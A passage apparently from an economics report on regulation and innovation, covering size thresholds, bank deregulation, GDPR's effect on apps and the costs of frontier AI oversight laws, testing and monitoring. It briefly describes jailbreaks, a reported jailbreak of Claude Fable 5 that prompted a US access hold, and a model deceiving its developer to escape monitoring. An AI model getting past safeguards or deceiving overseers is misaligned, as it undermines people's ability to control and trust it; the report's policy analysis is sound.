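The threshold mainly discouraged minor inventions. When Aghion and colleagues looked only at the 10 percent of patents that later inventors cited most, the drop just below 50 employees almost disappeared. They also measured originality by comparing the text of each patent with earlier patents in the same field. This measure has a correlation of only 0.1 with citations, but it gave the same result.

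A company has little reason to take on a works council and the other obligations just to grow from 49 employees to 51, but an invention that could double its size is still worth pursuing. Companies near the threshold also kept inventing labour-saving technology, which let them produce more without hiring. In a version of the model with both minor and radical inventions, the loss of innovation is 5.3 percent, so the distinction makes little difference to the total.

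The result may apply only to size thresholds. Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney compared the patents of multinational companies across countries and found fewer radical inventions, but no fewer minor ones, where the law made it harder to dismiss workers. A company that fails at a risky project may need to lay off staff, so strict dismissal rules make risky projects less attractive.

### Listed companies and large banks

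American financial law also uses size thresholds. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers of listed companies to report every year on their company's controls against fraud and error, and requires an outside auditor to check the report. Regulators repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted those companies from the auditor's check.

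Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. He found that the duties made companies report earnings more cautiously, but that complying lowered small companies' market value. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found signs that some companies stayed below the threshold on purpose by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. This resembles what happened in France, although the American threshold depends on share value, so a company can stay under it without cutting jobs.

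Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) found that after 2002, listed American companies took fewer risks and spent less on research and equipment than British and Canadian ones. The act probably explains only part of the difference, because the collapse of the technology boom had hit American companies especially hard.

The Dodd-Frank Act also imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and even stricter supervision on those with more than $50 billion. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson (2018) found that banks approaching these thresholds slowed their growth. Congress raised the upper threshold to $250 billion in 2018.

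Capital rules are a proportional burden. They require a bank to raise a share of its funding from shareholders, who absorb losses, instead of borrowing it. In 2010 the Basel Committee, through which regulators agree on international banking rules, estimated that each extra percentage point of required capital lowers annual output by about 0.09 percent in the long run. A companion study estimated that during the transition to a 1.3-point increase, growth would be 0.03 percentage points a year lower for almost nine years, leaving output 0.22 percent below its normal path. Growth would then be slightly faster than normal as the economy recovered.

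Both estimates describe level effects, but most of the models behind them fix the long-run growth rate in advance and so could not have produced a growth-rate effect. The committee also expected safer banks to cause fewer financial crises, and judged this benefit larger than the cost.

### Did lifting limits on bank branches raise growth?

American states once restricted where banks could open branches. In 1975 only 14 states allowed statewide branching, and 12 banned branches altogether. By the end of 1992 all but three allowed statewide branching. Because the states acted in different years, economists can compare those that had lifted the limits with those that had not. The limits protected small banks from better-run competitors, whereas fixed compliance costs usually favour large companies.

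In *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, Jayaratne and Strahan (1997) estimated that lifting limits on branching cut the share of loans that banks wrote off from 1.2 to 0.6 percent. The average interest rate on loans fell from 11.5 to 11.1 percent. Banks did not lend more overall, but better banks made a larger share of the loans. In the six years around deregulation, the most profitable banks increased their share of a typical state's bank assets from 51 to 60 percent, compared with a rise of only two points in the six years before.

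State personal income per person also grew 0.51 percentage points a year faster after deregulation, compared with an average growth rate of 1.6 percent. Jayaratne and Strahan then estimated the gain at different intervals after deregulation.

| Years since deregulation | Extra yearly growth in personal income (percentage points) | Extra yearly growth in state output |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
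| 5–10 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| More than 10 | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If income growth returned to normal after ten years, deregulation made the states about 3.6 percent richer, which is a level effect. The output figures suggest a lasting rise in growth. Most states had only about ten years of data after deregulation, and Jayaratne and Strahan concluded that they could not tell whether the gain would last.

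*The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation* (Strahan, 2002) reports that growth picked up most in the entrepreneurial sector after deregulation. This makes sense if new companies depend more on local banks than large companies do. A rule that applies only to banks can therefore reduce the number of new companies in other industries.

Later studies found a temporary gain. Clarke (2004), in *Geographic Deregulation of Banking and Economic Growth*, used data from 1965 to 1994 and found that deregulation raised growth in the short run. Freeman (2005), in *Change-Point Analysis of the Growth Effects of State Banking Deregulation*, estimated when each state's growth changed and concluded that the faster growth was temporary in every case. He also found that many states seemed to have deregulated in response to economic conditions, so growth may have recovered anyway.

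Kroszner and Strahan found in *What Drives Deregulation?* that the timing of states' deregulation depended on the relative strength of interest groups. Large banks and small companies that relied on bank loans stood to gain, while small banks and insurance companies stood to lose. A state with many small, growing companies might therefore have deregulated early and grown quickly for reasons other than deregulation.

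In *Are two-way fixed-effect difference-in-differences estimates blowing smoke?*, Zdrojewski and Butler (2021) tested the method. They first reproduced the main result of Jayaratne and Strahan's 1996 paper, a gain of 0.94 percentage points a year, which is higher than 0.51 because it does not allow for regional business cycles. They then used the same method to estimate the effect of branching on smoking, which bank branches should hardly affect. The results implied that deregulation had led each person to buy five more packs of cigarettes a year, and the effect was statistically significant.

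The method went wrong because it compared states that were just deregulating with states that had already done so. If deregulation affects a state gradually, the early states are still changing and make a poor comparison. More than 60 percent of the weight in the estimates came from such comparisons. When Zdrojewski and Butler compared each state only with those that had not yet deregulated, the effect on cigarettes fell to 0.6 packs and the effect on income growth to 0.44 points, and neither was statistically significant.

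The re-test removes the best evidence that deregulation raised growth, but it leaves the question open, since a gain of 0.44 points a year would still be large. The evidence that any gain was permanent was always weaker, because it came from the few states that had deregulated early.

### Workarounds and sandboxes

Banks had been finding ways around the branching limits for most of a century. After 1890, groups of investors bought several banks and ran them as a chain, and holding companies later did the same. By the 1980s banks were reaching customers in other states through credit cards, loan offices and subsidiaries that were not legally banks. The limits became less useful to the small banks that had defended them, and so easier to repeal.

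Regulators impose a rule, companies find a way around it, and regulators write another rule to close the gap. The economist Edward Kane called this cycle the "regulatory dialectic". Merton Miller argued in 1986 that taxes and regulation had been the main spur to successful financial innovation over the previous twenty years. For example, American law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, which encouraged depositors to move their dollars to banks in London.

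Workarounds make a lasting slowdown less likely, because the burden of a rule shrinks as companies learn to avoid it. But if regulators respond to each workaround with another rule, the burden can ratchet up. Workarounds also make the flow of innovations a misleading measure, since some new financial products do little except avoid a rule.

Britain has tried to make entry cheaper by changing how companies meet the rules. In 2016 its Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new financial products on a limited number of real customers under supervision. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2020), in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, found that companies in the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital than those outside it, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. But the authority chooses which companies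 to admit, and investors may treat admission as a sign of quality, so the sandbox may have steered money towards certain start-ups without increasing the total.

### Europe's data protection law and the app stores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, two years after it became law. It gives people in the EU the right to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, wherever those companies are based. The maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Every company with revenue below €500 million therefore faces the same €20 million maximum, which could bankrupt a small developer.

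Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied the GDPR's effect on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. They also surveyed 650 German developers, 85 percent of whom complained of administrative burdens. Many mentioned the cost of legal advice and of appointing a data protection officer. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had given up altogether.

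About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of that year, the number of available apps had fallen by about a third from its peak of 2.8 million. The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so users lost little.

The fall in new apps could matter more. Entry fell by 47 percent after the law took effect. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent. The missing apps would therefore have included almost as large a share of hits as those that were released, which suggests that developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about 32 percent. This is a level effect, because the calculation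 compares two markets that have each settled at a steady size.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply by privacy researchers, argues that Google caused the drop. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The version that the University of Oxford (2022) published online adds that the Play Store lost about 117,000 apps in a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, a pace similar to its earlier decline.

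The reply is persuasive about the apps that left. Janßen and colleagues expected existing apps to leave only when the law took effect, but their quarterly data combine April's departures with June's. They concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike, but they did not discuss the December 2017 announcement. They also had no unaffected region for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU.

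Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because entry to Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply, also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 apps a quarter. But entry began to fall on both platforms in 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing after a decade of rapid growth.

Entry stayed low after the law took effect. In 2020 only about 60,000 new apps a quarter appeared in the Play Store. If 4 percent of apps leave each quarter, halving entry from 200,000 to 100,000 apps a quarter would cut the store's long-run size from 5 million apps to 2.5 million. The store would approach its new size over several years, so a study of only the first few years could mistake this level effect for a continuing decline.

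Compliance costs may also have been lower than the survey suggests, because many developers seem to have ignored the law. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the average app on Google Play sent data to about as many tracking companies in 2020 as in 2017, and that regulators did little to enforce the rules. Developers who carried on as before would have spent little on compliance, so that cost alone seems unlikely to have halved the number of new apps. But the risk of a €20 million fine may have deterred cautious developers even though regulators rarely imposed one.

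## What AI oversight requires and what it has cost so far

The new laws on advanced AI, unlike the GDPR, put their heaviest duties on a few large companies, so a regulator can follow each company closely.

Governments can oversee AI through evaluations, monitoring with incident reports, or licences. An evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. They also try to get past its safeguards, a practice developers call red-teaming. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards is called a jailbreak.

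Monitoring happens while people use the model. A smaller AI model, called a classifier, typically reads the requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. An incident-reporting rule requires the developer to tell the government if something goes seriously wrong. A licensing rule requires the developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### The state laws and the EU's AI Act

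California passed the first American law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

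Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents.

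SB 53 imposes no waiting period, because developers can publish the report on a new model on the day they release it. It also doesn't require them to hire outside testers, though large developers must disclose the extent to which outsiders were involved. Many companies already publish a "system card" with each new model, which can serve as the report if it contains the required information. A large part of the cost of complying with SB 53 therefore comes from work that the biggest developers were already doing.

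Legislators weakened the bill late in the process. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which listed these changes, called the bill "very light-touch". The state's attorney general enforces the fines, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

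New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state by the effective date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November the attorney general set up a dedicated unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

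Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and resembles the other two laws. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators dropped the same kind of requirement.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply.

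| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute above which it applies | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Yearly revenue above which the fullest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | No revenue line |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
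| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue, and the European maximum would be $600 million. The state laws rely more on publicity than on fines, because a developer that breaks its own published framework embarrasses itself as well as breaking the law.

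The three state laws arrived within about fifteen months, and each later one is stricter than California's in at least one respect. Requirements seem to be starting to ratchet up, though the additions so far are mostly paperwork that a developer can reuse from one state to the next. California's law also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves that rule.

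### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law yet regulates frontier models in this way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

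Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a model it judged dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the clearest licensing proposal of the three.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would have a growth-rate effect by design, while the other measures in these bills might slow progress only as a side effect. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

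### The hold on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a frontier model without any of these bills. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on Tuesday 9 June. By that Friday the Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and cited national security. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were American. Its other models stayed available.

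Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and had found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. Chow (2026) also reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways past the safeguards. These accounts don't establish whether the technique could have done serious harm.

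The order lasted 18 days. The department lifted it on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

In the earlier example of a technology that quadruples every year, an 18-day delay lowers the level by about 7 percent. The harm to Anthropic's research was smaller than that, because the models were already finished and American employees could still use them. But the company's foreign researchers lost access to its best tools while the order lasted.

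The hold's larger effect may be on what developers expect. A company that thinks the government could switch off its next model three days after launch has a reason to show officials the model earlier or agree to informal requests, as utilities with nearly finished reactors did. One episode is not enough to show whether AI developers will do the same, and the order used export-control powers that Congress did not design for reviewing AI models.

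### The cost of evaluations

Anthropic reports that it spent "thousands of hours" red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before launch, together with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. The figure covers only safeguards, not other tests of a new model. If the total were 4,000 hours, it would equal a year's work for two people at 2,000 hours each. That much labour is a trivial expense for a frontier developer, but the total excludes the staff who built the tests and the computing power they used.

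Calendar time is probably the scarcer resource. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months, according to a person the newspaper interviewed. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Competition shortened the tests when no American law set a minimum length, and California's law still sets none.

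The EU's code of practice comes closest to setting a testing period. It indicates that 20 business days, or about four weeks, is adequate for most evaluations. A developer can run much of this testing while it finishes the model, so testing need not delay the release by the full four weeks.

Outside evaluation also puts a developer's secrets at risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If a law forced companies to publish such evidence, rivals might catch up sooner, which could hurt the leader considerably even though it speeds up the rest of the industry.

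Developers could supply better figures than these. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators the same access as its internal risk teams. Regular figures on compute could show whether oversight takes a constant or shrinking share of a company's resources.

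### The computing overhead of monitoring

Monitoring uses compute every time someone uses the model, so its cost grows with the number of users. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, whose researchers in 2025 described classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. Running them raised the computing cost of serving the model by 23.7 percent.

In January 2026 the company reported a more efficient system that added only about 1 percent to the computing required. A very simple detector checks signals inside the model in every conversation and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The new system also refused fewer harmless requests.

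Suppose a developer uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. A 23.7 percent overhead on serving customers would take up the equivalent of about 12 percent of all its chips, and if the company couldn't buy more, some of those would come out of research. A 1 percent overhead would take up half a percent.

The cost of monitoring with classifiers fell more than twentyfold in about a year, although no law had required them. The saving resembles what the weak form of the Porter hypothesis predicts. But the figures cover one company and a narrow set of dangers. Checking what an AI agent does over several days could cost much more, since the monitor has to read far more material and understand its purpose.

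### Official estimates

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it published cost estimates for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. For an average system costing €170,000, it expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 and an outside check to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these add 5 to 9 percent to the system's cost.

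A provider also needs a quality management system, which a study for the Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Because this compliance cost is fixed, in the first year it would more than double the price of a single €170,000 system but add only about 1.6 to 2.4 percent to the price of each of a hundred such systems.

These were forecasts the Commission made before ChatGPT existed. They are little help in estimating the cost of the rules for frontier models, which the EU's governments and Parliament added to the act later.

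### Which rules apply below 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that the American compute thresholds miss many of its models. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The company later clarified that its count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). California's law also counts reinforcement learning, so these models fall below its threshold.

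| Training compute | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Not a frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
| Less than 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Lighter duties, unless the Commission designates the model |

A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that Kaplan's statement does not rule out Fable 5 and Mythos 5 having used more than 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. But SB 53 requires reports on new models and incidents only for frontier models, so Anthropic's smaller models would still be exempt from those reports. A developer that had trained only models below the threshold would have none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

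IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers similar remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. Many incidents would fall outside California's rules regardless of the threshold, because most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so makes a catastrophe more likely.

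Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

A lower threshold would also become less effective as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that pace, developers could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with only 10^25 in about 15 months. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

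Some researchers would rather measure the model than the computing used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect this loss, so a developer could use it to make a model much more capable without approaching the limit.

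### Early evidence on launches, investment and patents

The state laws are too new for a convincing study of their effects. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so most applications first filed since SB 53 took effect will not be public until July 2027 or later. Investment figures are available sooner, but the largest technology companies have been spending record sums on AI, so a small effect of the law would not be visible.

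Economists will struggle to measure the law's effect even with more data, because there is no group of similar developers that the law doesn't cover. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and all the leading American ones sell in California. Aghion and colleagues had many thousands of French companies to compare.

The evidence on launches consists mostly of individual cases. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but not in the EU until the end of February 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. These companies also had to consider the GDPR, so the cases cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act. Like the drug lag, delayed or withheld launches are also a poor measure of how fast the industry advances.

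In an early government intervention, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there from the end of March to the end of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose at the same time.

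The ban therefore disrupted users sharply but only briefly, even though it lasted four weeks. It provides much less evidence about the effects on AI developers, because OpenAI's research was in the United States and continued as before. A similar ban might do more harm now that programmers rely on AI for much more of their work.

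## AI testing and monitoring that run alongside development

Most of the oversight AI developers now face lets them start work on the next model, but it uses chips and staff that could otherwise go into that model. It therefore acts as a proportional burden. The delay it causes depends mainly on how fast the developer's computing power is growing.

### Why a constant burden causes a constant delay

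The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Let F be capability, K the developer's total compute and x the share that goes to capability research. In slightly different notation, capability advances at the rate

dF/dt = p(F) (xK)^ε

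Here p(F) is the productivity of research at capability F, which rises if better models help with research. The term (xK)^ε is research capacity, and the exponent ε measures the returns to compute. Gan assumes that ε is 1/2, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. If compute grows at rate G and the share x stays the same, research capacity grows at rate γ = εG. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve.

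Now suppose oversight permanently multiplies research speed by m, a number below 1. To reach a given capability, the developer needs the same total research capacity, added up since the start, whether or not it faces oversight. A developer without oversight that gets there at date t₀ has accumulated an amount proportional to

z = e^(γt₀) − 1

By date t, the burdened developer has accumulated m(e^(γt) − 1). Setting the two equal gives its arrival date:

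t = (1/γ) ln(1 + z/m)

The delay, t − t₀, starts at zero and grows. As z becomes large, the delay approaches

(1/γ) ln(1/m)

and it never exceeds this limit. If oversight takes half of research compute, m is 1/√2 and the limit is six months. On a path that would have taken 18 months, z is about 1.83, so the developer finishes in month 22.1, or 4.1 months late.

| Month in which a developer without oversight reaches a milestone | Delay if oversight takes 10% of research compute (months) | Same, if compute never grows | Delay if oversight takes 50% (months) | Same, if compute never grows |
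|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 14.9 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 24.9 |
| Limit | 0.9 | none | 6.0 | none |

A permanent 10 percent levy on research compute never delays a developer by more than about one month, because a developer with half the research share has, at every date, the research compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier. Gan uses this in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), to show that a developer could spend its first six months entirely on safety and then follow its original path with half the research share, exactly six months late, though a developer that starts research at once does better.

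If oversight takes a share b of research compute, m is (1 − b)^ε, and the limit of the delay simplifies to (1/G) ln(1/(1 − b)). This is the time research compute takes to grow back to its previous level. The returns to compute, ε, do not change this limit and affect only how quickly the delay approaches it. Halving research compute delays the 18-month path by 2.9 months if ε is 0.3 and by 5.4 months if ε is 1.

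The productivity term p(F) also cancels out, so the delay stays bounded even if every discovery makes the next one easier, as in Romer's model. In the first section, a constant burden slowed growth forever if φ was 1, but the number of researchers there was constant. When research capacity grows, the same burden causes a fixed lag instead.

A fixed lag in time can still mean a large gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, research at the end of the 18 months is ten times as productive as at the start and has 2.8 times the capacity, so capability advances 28 times as fast. A one-month lag therefore leaves a far larger capability gap at the end than at the start.

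### The assumptions behind the numbers

The 18-month path comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Gan assumes the square-root returns and the tenfold rise in research productivity. None of these inputs measures how AI research responds to oversight.

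The growth rate of compute is the most important assumption, and Gan calls the assumed rate a fast case. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, so it doubled about every six months. But Anthropic was growing faster than most developers, and spending is not the same as computing power. If compute grows more slowly, the delay lengthens in proportion.

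| Share of research compute that oversight takes | Longest delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 months | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 33% | 3.5 months | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 12.0 | 24.0 |

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, using rough labels for each job. If that share is typical, ending the work would bring Anthropic's models forward by at most about 16 days, and by less if some of it also improves capability. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Spending a third would delay a developer's models by no more than three and a half months at the fast growth rate.

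If compute stopped growing, the delay would increase without limit. With a 10 percent levy, the developer would fall a further 0.65 months behind every year, a lasting slowdown of about 5 percent.

Gan also assumes that oversight does not change how much compute a developer buys. This assumption matters most when the compute for oversight comes from the customers' share. In the model, taking compute from customers does not delay development, because capability research keeps its full share. In Gan's main scenario, cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35 percent and giving the difference to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, though the 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment. But a developer that serves fewer customers earns less, and might buy fewer chips the following year. Taking the same compute from research would slow development at once but leave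 more revenue to pay for growth.

Oversight uses staff as well as chips, but Gan's equation includes only chips. Suppose research speed also rises with the square root of the number of researchers. A rule that permanently assigns a tenth of them to oversight would cause the same maximum delay of 0.9 months, even if the developer never hired more researchers, because growing compute would keep raising research capacity.

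### Burdens that grow faster than compute

The delay stays constant only if oversight takes a constant share of research compute. With compute quadrupling every year, oversight's compute needs could also quadruple every year without increasing its share. If those needs grew more slowly, the share would shrink and the delay would eventually approach zero.

If the compute needed for oversight instead grew sixfold a year, starting at 10 percent of research compute, its share would reach 15 percent after one year and 51 percent after four. During the sixth year, oversight would need more than the developer's entire research compute. Tightening requirements more gradually would also have a growth-rate effect. If each year's new requirements used a tenth of the remaining research compute, usable research compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the developer would fall about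 one more month behind every year.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are the most likely source of such growth. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine AI models through nine sets of agent tests once each. A single run is a poor measure of reliability. On one well-known test, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on one attempt to 25 percent when it had to get the same task right eight times in a row. Running all the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

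The repeated tests would cost a frontier developer about $36,000 per model, under 0.1 percent of the $50–100 million that the article gives as the cost of training a frontier model. Tests would have to become hundreds of times more expensive relative to training before their computing cost alone approached a 10 percent levy. The expense is a much bigger problem for universities and other outside testers, which don't have such budgets.

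### Tests that models outgrow

People who can design and run good tests may be scarcer than compute. METR, for example, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. By early 2026, frontier models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of them, according to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).

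METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not tell the limit of its abilities. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that even an expanded set of tasks was nearly used up and that METR would have to design longer ones.

More money would not quickly solve this. A METR employee, replying to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, wrote that long tasks are hard to make for reasons other than cost. METR had built a new set with Epoch AI, but models seem to have mastered part of it before it was finished. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring whether a model succeeds 99 percent of the time, which matters more for safety than 50 percent, would need many more tasks.

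Tests that get longer with each model generation can turn a constant delay into a growing one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and an outside team needs one month to test the first. If each generation takes 25 percent longer to test, the eighth takes 4.8 months. From then on, a team that tests one model at a time falls further behind with every generation. If releases have to wait for the results, the pace of testing limits the pace of releases.

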